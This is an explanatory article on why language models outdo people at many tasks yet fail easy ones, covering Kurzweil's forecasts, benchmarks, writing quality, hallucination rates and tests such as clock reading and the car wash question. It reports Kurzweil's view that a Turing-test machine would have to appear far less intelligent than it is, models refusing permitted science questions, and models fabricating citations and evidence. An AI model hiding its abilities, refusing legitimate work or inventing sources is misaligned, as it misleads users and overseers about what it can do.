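# Why language models surpass people at many tasks and still lack some human abilities

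## What did Kurzweil say, and what is a jagged capability profile?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to write essays, answer questions, translate and program. The models do much of this faster than any person could, and on more subjects than any person has studied, but they fail at some things that most people find easy. Researchers call this uneven pattern of ability "jagged".

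Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s and now holds a research post at Google. He has often said, in effect, that a language model can write about almost any subject faster than a human author but still lacks a few ordinary human abilities. He expects models to gain those abilities by 2029.

### Kurzweil's statements

Kurzweil made the point before modern language models existed. In 2011 IBM's question-answering computer, Watson, beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. *AI systems will prove useful long before they become self aware* (2014) reprints Kurzweil's comment from October 2011 that Watson understood language less well than people do and won through the speed and reliability of its memory. He later called Watson "a pretty weak reader on each page" but said it had read 200 million pages,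 according to Slashdot. The weak reading showed in Watson's lower-ranked guesses, which viewers could see on screen. Wink, in notes on Kurzweil's book *The Singularity is Nearer*, mentions "universal suffrage" appearing for a clue whose answer was the European Parliament.

Kurzweil has discussed language models mostly in talks and interviews, and the website LifeArchitect.ai gathers transcripts of these in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025). Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, so the wording is approximate and some speaker labels are wrong.

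In April 2022, Kurzweil told a reunion of Singularity University, which he co-founded, that the models were better than humans in many ways and "not quite there" in others. He said people who had a piece of writing to hand in could already have a model write it, and could ask again if they didn't like the first answer. He thought the models were weak at inference, which involves working out what a statement implies and reasoning in several steps. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode the same year, he said a model would correctly answer that ten elephants have forty legs but would get the answer wrong for eleven elephants.

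By March 2023 Kurzweil was impressed enough to compare language models with the invention of writing. When someone in the audience then asked about robots, he replied that AI could do "fantastic things with language" but that nobody had a machine that could take the dishes from a table and put them in the dishwasher.

Kurzweil drew the contrast most fully in an interview for the AI for Good summit, which the collection dates to August 2023. He said a model would give an intelligent answer about philosophy, physics or any other field, thousands of times faster than a person, and that even Einstein had no such range. But if a user put a sentence in quotation marks and asked how many E's it contained, one of the popular models got the number wrong. He said there were still "a few things that humans can do easily" and the models could not, but he thought models would be able to do them within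 the next few years. When the interviewer asked whether computers would always remain worse than people at anything, he said no, not even at emotional intelligence.

In October 2024 he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that a model can answer any question well and, if the user dislikes the answer, put it another way. "No human being today can do that," he added. (The transcript runs the two men's words together in this paragraph, but the remark fits what Kurzweil says elsewhere.)

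These are a heavy user's impressions, not measurements, and they are not always consistent. In March 2023 Kurzweil said that language models could write code perfectly. In October 2024, with much better models available, he said they were not quite at the level of a professional programmer. His examples of failure also go out of date quickly, as he has pointed out himself. In the March 2023 talk he recalled a critic's complaint that models could not do math problems posed in words, and said that it had stopped being true within a year. The examples of the elephants and the E's show the kind of gap he had in mind, but they are evidence about the models of 2022 and 2023, and listing the failures of current models would require new tests.

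His 2024 book has a more general list, from which Wink records three remaining shortcomings: contextual memory, common sense and social interaction. Contextual memory is roughly the ability to keep track of how everything in a long text or conversation fits together. Kurzweil had touched on it in December 2022, when he said that a model could produce several coherent pages but not yet a coherent novel. He acknowledged that not many humans can write one either.

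### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil predicts in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a machine will pass a valid Turing test by 2029, a date he first published in 1999. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, all unseen, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which one it is. Turing left the rules vague. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a strict version, and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a valid test should last for hours and use a judge who knows what computers can and cannot do.

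Kurzweil derives the date mainly from the falling price of computing power. He says most of the experts at a Stanford conference on the forecast thought the goal was achievable but about a hundred years away. He writes that the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus had moved to match his date by May 2022, and at one point was as early as 2026.

Kurzweil's forecast bears on uneven ability because he holds that a machine able to pass the test would have to hide much of what it can do. If it solved any mathematical problem instantly, the judges would know they were talking to a machine, so it would have to "appear far less intelligent" than it was. He told audiences twice in 2023 that developers would have to dumb the machine down.

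Kurzweil therefore expects machines to reach human level in different abilities at different times. On his account, a machine that passes the Turing test in 2029 will have overtaken the best humans in most fields some time before. Its weakest abilities delay the date, because a competent judge needs to find only one of them. The *capability ceiling* is the hardest work a system can do at its best, and the *capability floor* is the level it reaches even on its weakest abilities. Kurzweil's forecast for the Turing test is in effect a forecast of when the floor will be high enough to pass.

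He is less precise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across all mental work. In June 2024 he told Science Friday, in *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), that with AGI a computer "can do anything a human can do", and that this too would come by 2029. TWiT, a podcast network, quotes a more demanding definition, under which AGI matches an expert in every field. In a *Guardian* interview that same month, he separated AGI from human-level AI. He judged human-level AI against the top people in each skill, and said a few skills might lag some years beyond 2029. His examples, in the passage that ZME Science reproduces, were writing Oscar-winning screenplays and generating deep new philosophical ideas. He said AGI means doing everything that any human can do, but better, and that it sounds harder but is coming at the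 same time.

Those last two statements are hard to reconcile. If AI still trails the best screenwriters in 2031, it will not yet be able to do everything that any human can do, so AGI in the stricter sense will not have arrived. The forecast is more plausible on the looser reading, where "human-level" means matching humans in most respects.

Kurzweil repeated the date at a conference in Barcelona in March 2025. In a later conversation with Diamandis, excerpted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said that many things resembling AGI would appear in 2026 but would not convince people that it had arrived.

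### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. The design loosely follows the connections between brain cells. In the general training method Kurzweil describes, the weights start out random, and so do the network's answers. The training program compares each answer with the correct one, strengthens the connections that favoured the correct answer and weakens those that favoured a wrong one. After enough examples, the network gives correct answers without help.

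Developers train language models in two main stages. In the first, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process across a large part of the public internet and many books.

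Training a language model only to predict the next word gives it a broad range of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from eight million web pages. *Can GPT-3 Pass a Writer’s Turing Test?* (2020) recounts that it could write stories and poems, answer questions about a passage, summarise, and do basic translation, all without separate training for each task.

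A model can also be more accurate than the material it learned from. Kurzweil cites experiments in which a network reached well above 90 per cent accuracy even though only 60 per cent of its training labels were correct. Random errors cancel out because they point in different directions, but a mistake shared by most of the training text does not.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers questions or attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded attempts more probable. The reward may reflect which answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as running code against tests or comparing a result with a known solution. Researchers call a reward from an automatic check a *verifiable reward*.

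### Benchmarks and human baselines

Researchers test what a trained model can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score of 80 per cent alone does not show whether people would do better or worse, so a comparison with humans also needs a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

Whether a model has reached human level can depend on which people it is compared with. In the October 2024 conversation in *Ray Kurzweil*, Diamandis mentioned that a recent OpenAI model had scored 120 on an IQ test, where the average person scores 100 by definition. Kurzweil replied that some people score higher than that. The model had therefore passed the average adult but not the highest-scoring people. Kurzweil's own comparisons shift in a similar way. When he says that no human can answer questions on every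 subject, he is comparing the model with one person at a time, and any one person is ignorant of most subjects. A physicist asked only about physics would be harder for the model to beat.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

People noticed long before language models that different things are hard for machines and for humans. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known account of this in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Programmers had found it fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but extremely hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Moravec argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve perception and movement, so these feel effortless to us even though they require enormous computation. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it seems harder than it is because people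 are not especially good at it. Kurzweil discusses this idea, now known as Moravec's paradox, in his 2024 book. Wink condenses it to the rule that tasks hard for humans are easy for machines and vice versa, which is broader than what Moravec claimed.

Kurzweil's dishwasher example clearly fits the paradox, but his other examples fit it badly. Counting the E's in a sentence needs no body, and evolution did not prepare people for it. Children learn it at school, along with the multiplication needed to work out how many legs eleven elephants have. Language models therefore introduced a second kind of unevenness, in which ability varies across written tasks, even though a machine might have been expected to do equally well on all of them.

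The word "jagged" came into use for this second kind. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment with management consultants. It describes the boundary between the tasks that AI does well and those it does badly as jagged, because two tasks that seem equally difficult to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, wrote of "jagged intelligence". He was struck that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems and then claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. He observed that the models' abilities do not grow together the way a person's tend to from birth to adulthood.

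### Two profiles

A *capability profile* shows a system's results on several abilities separately, without averaging them. Two invented examples illustrate Karpathy's contrast. Both cover writing an essay on an obscure subject, answering questions about physics, counting the objects in a photograph, and loading a dishwasher. The scores are scaled so that a typical adult gets 50 on each.

The first profile is of a child who grows up to be typical. The child scores about 25 on all four at age ten, about 40 at fifteen, and about 50 at twenty. On a graph, the profile is a level line that moves up as the child gets older.

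The second profile belongs to an AI system built around a language model. It scores 95 on the essay, 85 on physics, 15 on counting and 5 on the dishwasher. Its average is 50, the same as the typical adult's, but none of its scores is close to 50. A year later, a new version scores 99, 95, 20 and 6. The average has risen to 55, but the system still can't load the dishwasher.

The second profile is jagged here because its high and low points are in different places from those of a typical human profile, so jaggedness is relative to the profile used for comparison. The adult's line is level partly because the scale gives a typical adult 50 on everything. Real individuals depart from that line, some by a lot. If the scale instead gave a typical language model 50 on everything, humans would look jagged, with low scores for physics and very high scores for doing the dishes.

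## In what sense do language models already exceed people?

A language model can exceed people in speed, cost, breadth (the range of subjects one system covers) or depth (the hardest work it can do in one field). The word "superhuman" doesn't distinguish among these, although a system can exceed people in some and not others. For example, a model can currently write about a thousand pages on chemistry in four hours, but a chemist might not learn anything from them.

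A language model can be compared with the average adult, the best expert in each field, or one person who has to answer in every field. The choice matters a great deal on GPQA, a test of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that searching the web would help little. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that experts with PhDs got 65 per cent right, while skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent, even with access to the web. R&D World, reporting on Stanford University's *AI Index*, puts the expert baseline higher, at 81.2 per cent, and the best model's score in 2025 at 93 per cent.

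A physicist who scored 81 per cent in physics and 34 per cent in each of the other two sciences would average about 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of questions from all three. The model would beat that physicist by about 43 points and a panel of three experts, one for each science, by about 12. Adding law, medicine and medieval history to the test would widen the model's lead over the physicist, but not necessarily over a panel with an expert in each subject. The average adult would presumably do no better than the skilled outsiders. The claim that models know more than people is therefore safest when it means that they know more than any one person.

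### The speed and cost of an essay

Kurzweil's claim of "thousands of times faster" can be checked with a 1,000-word essay. Models write in tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages. At 500 words a page, the essay is roughly 1,330 tokens. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes 45 to 49 tokens a second, so it writes the essay in just under half a minute. Before writing, it also spends time on hidden reasoning, and how long depends on the effort setting.

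The human side of the comparison is an assumption: three hours of reading and two of writing, for someone new to the subject.

| Effort setting | Wait before the answer | Writing | Total | Compared with five hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 seconds | 27 seconds | 30 seconds | about 600 times faster |
| Medium | 6 seconds | 29 seconds | 35 seconds | about 500 times faster |
| Maximum | 200 seconds | 30 seconds | 230 seconds | about 80 times faster |

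For a single essay, "hundreds of times" faster is more accurate than "thousands". The model on its medium setting is only about 100 times faster than a person who already knows the subject and drafts the essay in an hour.

At OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens, the essay's text costs about 7 cents. At maximum effort, the hidden reasoning might add another 45 cents, if the model produces it at the same rate as the text.

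Smaller models are much cheaper. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles for roughly $3,500, or a third of a cent each. The articles they compared across models averaged 885 words. At five hours per article, one person working full time would need about 2,500 years to write a million.

The advantage shrinks on harder work. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals 70.9 per cent of the time on well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, at 11 times their speed and less than 1 per cent of the cost. On the demanding tasks in its index, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took 19 minutes and cost $6.24 per task on average.

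The essay calculation also favours the model because it includes three hours of reading for the person but none for the model, which writes from what it learned in training. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how good and how accurate the essay is.

### How good the writing is

People often can't tell a model's writing from a person's. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews experiments on this. In one, running coaches often could not tell whether a model had written a half-marathon training plan. In another, psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice. University lecturers did slightly better than chance on academic prose, recognising 57 per cent of the AI texts and 64 per cent of the human ones.

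A text can pass as human without being good, so preference is a harder test. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes with three language models. The writers and the models imitated 50 acclaimed authors, and judges compared the results in pairs without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from a prompt with examples, expert judges preferred the human text in 82.7 per cent of cases. After the models were fine-tuned (trained further) on those authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI text in 62 per cent of cases. Lay judges preferred the AI text both before and after fine-tuning.

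*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) gives reason for caution about that last result. It reports a similar comparison with 516 college-educated general readers, who judged the prompted models' excerpts better written in 50 to 62 per cent of trials, depending on the model. But these readers barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08, against 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers. The general readers' preference therefore holds on average but does not reflect a shared standard of good prose. The MFA-trained readers came closer to sharing a standard, and by that standard the prompted models were well behind trained writers. The fine-tuned models did surpass trained writers, but at imitating a known author in a short excerpt, which is a narrower skill than writing an original book.

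The evidence is thinner for essays that argue a case. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) asked people to compare one AI text with one human text. About 54 per cent thought the human text was better, and 25 per cent preferred the AI text. Those percentages mean little because they come from a single pair of texts, but the readers who rated the AI text as equal or better mistook its fabricated evidence for real research data.

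Readers may rate a text lower merely because they suspect that AI wrote it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that admissions staff gave markedly lower ratings to essays they thought very likely to be AI-written. Their guesses agreed with a detection program only about 70 per cent of the time, so some applicants probably received lower ratings for essays they had written themselves.

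### Accuracy on obscure subjects

*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of whether a model's writing becomes shorter or vaguer when it has less information about a subject. The researchers asked GPT-5 and two much smaller models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, which they had sorted by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. A program broke each answer into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

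Wikipedia supported 74 to 88 per cent of GPT-5's claims about the best-known subjects, depending on the category, and 50 to 63 per cent of its claims about the least-known. The answers hardly changed. Their length changed most for rivers, from about 12 sentences and 30 claims for the best-known to 10 sentences and 27 claims for the least-known. The share of supported claims fell by a third, while the number of claims fell by less than a tenth. Vocabulary narrowed somewhat for rare rivers and disasters, but a reader of one answer would be unlikely to notice.

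An unsupported claim can still be true. GPT-5 wrote that tropical storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength, and the checker found no support for this on the storm's own page but did find it on a page that linked there. Saeed and Razniewski therefore sorted claims into supported, refuted and unverifiable. Their articles started from the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed links to increasingly distant subjects. The share of supported claims fell from 94 per cent one link away (in a sample of only ten articles) to 56 per cent six links away. Unverifiable claims accounted for nearly all of the change, growing from 4 to 43 per cent, while the refuted share never rose above 2 per cent.

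Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model is mostly right and that the reference works are incomplete. Their data can't establish this, because if a model invents a detail about a minor official, a website is unlikely to contradict it, and it will count as unverifiable too. Numbers are easier to check, and Braslavski and colleagues also compared the river lengths in the answers with a database. GPT-5 was off by an average of 10 per cent for the best-known rivers, 4 per cent for the middle group and 17 per cent for the least-known. The small Llama model's error rose from 7 per cent for the best-known rivers to 63 per cent for the least-known. So accuracy falls on rare subjects, and it falls much further in smaller models.

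Some newer models make fewer claims about obscure subjects than about popular ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured precision, the share of a model's claims that are correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that it states. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 0.47 on popular subjects to 0.34 on obscure ones, but its precision rose from 0.62 to 0.69. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on obscure subjects by both measures. Fluency usually declines less than accuracy when a subject is rare, but developers can train a model to make fewer claims in such cases.

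Language models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its rate is 50 per cent. Artificial Analysis reports that the highest accuracy on the current version of the test is 68 per cent and the lowest hallucination rate is 4 per cent, achieved by different models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a model that scored better overall than its predecessor, but whose hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50 per cent, because it answered more often when unsure.

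Language models also invent references more often where their training data is sparse. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders and looked up all 176 citations. The model had invented 35 of them. The rate was 6 per cent for depression, which has a very large literature, and 28 to 29 per cent for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. *GhostCite* (2026) found that models had invented 28 per cent of the citations they dated to 2000 and 99 per cent of those they dated to 2025, a year their training data barely covered.

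Web search helps but doesn't eliminate the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems, most of which could search. Depending on the system, between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. A Google system that searches in many steps and writes long reports did worst, while OpenAI's equivalent did much better at 3.5 per cent. With a tool for testing their own links, three models reduced confirmed dead links to below 1 per cent. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, but the study did not measure how often this happens.

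### Depth in one field

Scores on tests of depth have risen very fast, though the tests differ in what the model had to do and what help it had.

GPQA is a multiple-choice test. Its human experts were scored on questions in their own subjects, so a model that beats them is ahead of PhD holders in three sciences, though not necessarily the leading researchers. Users can get lower scores in practice because developers block some scientific questions for safety reasons. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when an older model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56 per cent when the testers counted refusals as failures.

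Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. In early 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent, according to Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The two scores are not fully comparable, because Fable 5.2 had tools, which on this exam usually means web search and the ability to run code, and the 2025 models worked without them. The 2025 score was also low by design, since the exam's makers removed questions that the models of the time could already answer. Even so, hardly anyone could answer more than a small part of the exam, because the questions come from so many specialities.

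Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote these research-level problems, each with a definite answer that a program can check. The best model solved about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch usually lets a model run code as it works, with no human guidance, and scores the final answer without requiring a proof.

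On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks and runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof after confirming that every file compiled, that the theorem in the files was the real Riemann hypothesis, and that the argument used no unproved assumptions.

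Claude had a good deal of help from Alpöge, who chose to adapt a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". He is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new partial result.

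International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude and a leading mathematician proved a conjecture that no mathematician had managed to prove in 167 years. This is the best evidence that a model's depth can exceed that of the leading experts, at least for parts of a problem, though the model was working with one of those experts. The article quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard, who was "super excited" by the result but said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

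Mathematics also suits language models unusually well, because a computer can check the work. In other sciences, their results against experts are mixed. The best models outscored chemists on average on a chemistry test, according to *AI Index* results listed by R&D World. But on PaperArena, which tests research work with scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8 per cent and PhD experts scored 83.5 per cent. Those figures predate the models of autumn 2026, which may have closed some of the gap.

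### What language adds to speed and memory

One could fairly object that computers have always been faster and had better memories than people. Twenty years ago, a search engine could already search more text in a second than anyone could read in a lifetime.

In the essay example, however, that speed applied to only one step. If finding the sources takes one of the five hours, a search engine that does it instantly still leaves four hours of reading them, choosing what matters and putting it into sentences, so the writer is only 1.25 times as fast. A language model does those steps too, so its speed applies to the whole job.

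Older software also needed a programmer for each kind of task. A chess program could not draft a letter, and a spreadsheet could not explain its results to a beginner. A user can now describe a new task to a language model in a sentence, get an answer, and ask for a simpler one. Older software, however fast, could not offer this breadth because no one could write a separate program for every request people might make.

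Combining memory with language has also introduced a new fault, since a model can make unsupported claims where a database with no entry would return nothing. When asked about a little-known river, GPT-5 wrote about ten fluent sentences, but Wikipedia supported only half of the claims in them.

The Riemann proof combined the old strength of computers with the new one. Lean checks steps quickly and tirelessly, but it does not come up with an argument. Claude could come up with one but could also make mistakes, and Lean would not accept a proof that contained them.

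## What can most people do that the models cannot do reliably?

When a language model fails at something easy, it may have made a mistake on a task it usually gets right, or it may lack the ability altogether. Repeating the question helps to tell which. If a model counts the mugs in a photograph correctly nine times out of ten, it can count mugs, and the tenth answer is a lapse. If it can't carry today's experience over to tomorrow, asking again won't help. Users can catch many lapses by checking the answer, but they have to work around a missing ability.

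In early 2026, the best models failed some easy tasks that the best models of that autumn could do, so a failure rate means little without the date of the test.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Some are text only and others come with an image. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Other questions involve simple arithmetic or everyday physics, or instruct the model not to answer in its usual way.

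The Google researchers started with mistakes that people posted on X and Reddit. They sorted these and other examples into 23 narrow skills and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if people could answer it without special knowledge and a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd. In tests in May or June 2026, at least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries. From the questions that passed, they built 136 families of four similar questions.

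The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers included only questions that some model had failed. They deliberately left out the many easy questions that models answer correctly every time. Developers had also released better models by the time the exam appeared in November. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

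The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, a measure called *pass@1*. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, *family pass^4*, which counts a family of similar questions as passed only if the model answers every question correctly on every try. On this measure the five models averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

Whether the mistakes look scattered or concentrated depends on how many answers must be right for a family to pass. The measure must cover more than four answers, one for each question in the family, although four would roughly fit the average result. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with mistakes falling at random, would pass 0.97⁴ of the families, or 88.5 per cent, which is close to the real average. But a model whose pass@1 rounds to 96 per cent gets at most 4.5 per cent of its answers wrong.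 With four answers per family, those mistakes would spoil at most 4 × 4.5 = 18 per cent of the families, even if no two fell in the same one, and the lowest of the five models failed 19.5 per cent. Four tries at each of the four questions would make sixteen answers.

A model gives 2,176 answers, sixteen per family, and gets about 65 of them wrong, or 3 per cent. If those mistakes were random, 61 per cent of families (0.97¹⁶) would have no wrong answers and about 52 families would have at least one. Only about 19 do, so the mistakes are concentrated. Those families have three or four wrong answers out of sixteen on average, which means the model is usually right even there. None of the top five models failed any family completely. But because the mistakes recur in the same places, a user who runs into one has a fair chance of running into it again.

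Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Smaller and cheaper models are also far less consistent than the top five. The lowest family pass^4 score among the twelve models that the paper plots was 18.6 per cent, although that model too could get nearly every family right at least some of the time.

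People might not score 100 per cent on the same measure. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can complete, which is a weaker requirement than one person getting all sixteen answers right. Someone counting mugs in one photograph after another would probably make occasional mistakes.

### Reading a clock

ClockBench, a test by Alek Safar, measures how well models read the time from pictures of analogue clocks. People get about 90 per cent right, while the best model on the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* scored 39.4 per cent. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a newer result from Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 50.6 per cent and people scored 90.1 per cent. OpenAI has released several stronger models since the *AI Index* came out in April, so the gap may be smaller now.

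The difficulty is in reading the dial. The Decoder reports that when a model read the time correctly, it almost always added hours or converted between time zones correctly too. Safar suggests that unusual clock designs are rare in training data and that a clock face is hard to describe in words.

Reasoning for longer did not improve scores on the older leaderboard, and may have lowered them. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8 per cent, while GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Pro, which reason at length before answering, both scored 11.1 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen model scored 39.4 per cent in its ordinary version and 14.4 per cent in its "Thinking" version. Kelly and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect with images. If a model misreads the position of the hour hand, further reasoning based on that position can't correct the mistake.

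A score of 50 per cent could mean that GPT-5.4 always reads half of the clocks correctly and never the other half, or that it reads any clock correctly about half the time. In the first case it would be unable to read some kinds of clock face, and in the second it would have very frequent lapses. Either way, most people read clocks much more reliably than the best model did in the spring of 2026.

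### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four told him to walk, but he needed to drive because the car has to be there to be washed. The question spread quickly because the right answer is obvious once someone points it out.

Four days later the AI company Opper published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. When asked once, 42 of the 53 models answered "walk", typically explaining that the distance was short and walking would save fuel. Opper then asked each model ten times. Five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 never were. One of the eleven models that had passed on the first try, Perplexity's Sonar, gave the reason that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution, so driving was cleaner.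 It gave the same reason in all ten later tries but concluded each time that the user should walk.

Opper also arranged for 10,000 people to answer the same question by choosing one of two buttons. Only 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected far more, and notes that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, did about as well as the average person. But GPT-5 changed its answer from one try to the next, whereas each person answered only once. The human figure could therefore mean that about seven people in ten would get the question right every time.

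Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked at how the models arrive at their answers. They used seven models whose weights anyone can download, because researchers can read the exact probabilities that such a model gives to each answer. They calculated a score,

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

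If a model fully took account of the fact that the car must be at the car wash, the distance would make no difference. Its score for the car wash would be negative at 10 metres and at 10 kilometres alike. None of the seven models behaved like that. In each one, the score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee, and was lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

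*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ, where δ is negative.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First distance at which it favours driving for coffee | First distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

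For Qwen3-32B, a score of 8.4 means odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking, and 4.9 means about 130 to 1. The need for the car therefore reduced the odds more than thirtyfold, but the short distance had such a large effect that they still strongly favoured walking. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer only because it barely favoured walking even for coffee ten metres away, so a small shift was enough to change its recommendation to driving.

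Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question. When they removed or changed the distance, every model moved towards driving. Changing the purpose of the trip had smaller and less consistent effects. They treat this only as a rough indication that distance outweighed purpose, because the size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement wording.

A model can give the right answer out of habit, as GPT-OSS-120B shows. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by only a word or two. An unstated requirement applies in one version but not in the other, so a good answer has to change. For example, a couch is too heavy to carry home, but a lamp isn't. Each model's score was the rate at which it chose the cautious option when the requirement applied, minus the rate at which it did so when the requirement didn't apply. Human raters scored 0.87, but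 this is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep. The ten models, in the versions available in July 2026, scored between 0.41 and 0.88, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the raters.

The strongest models rarely missed a requirement, and more often applied one that wasn't there. The exception was the car wash type of question, in which something has to be physically present at the destination. Across the ten models, they gave the cautious, correct answer to these questions only 73 per cent of the time, against 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds of requirement. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time on average. The famous car wash question therefore makes models look worse at handling hidden requirements in general than they are, but they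 still often got questions of its type wrong in July.

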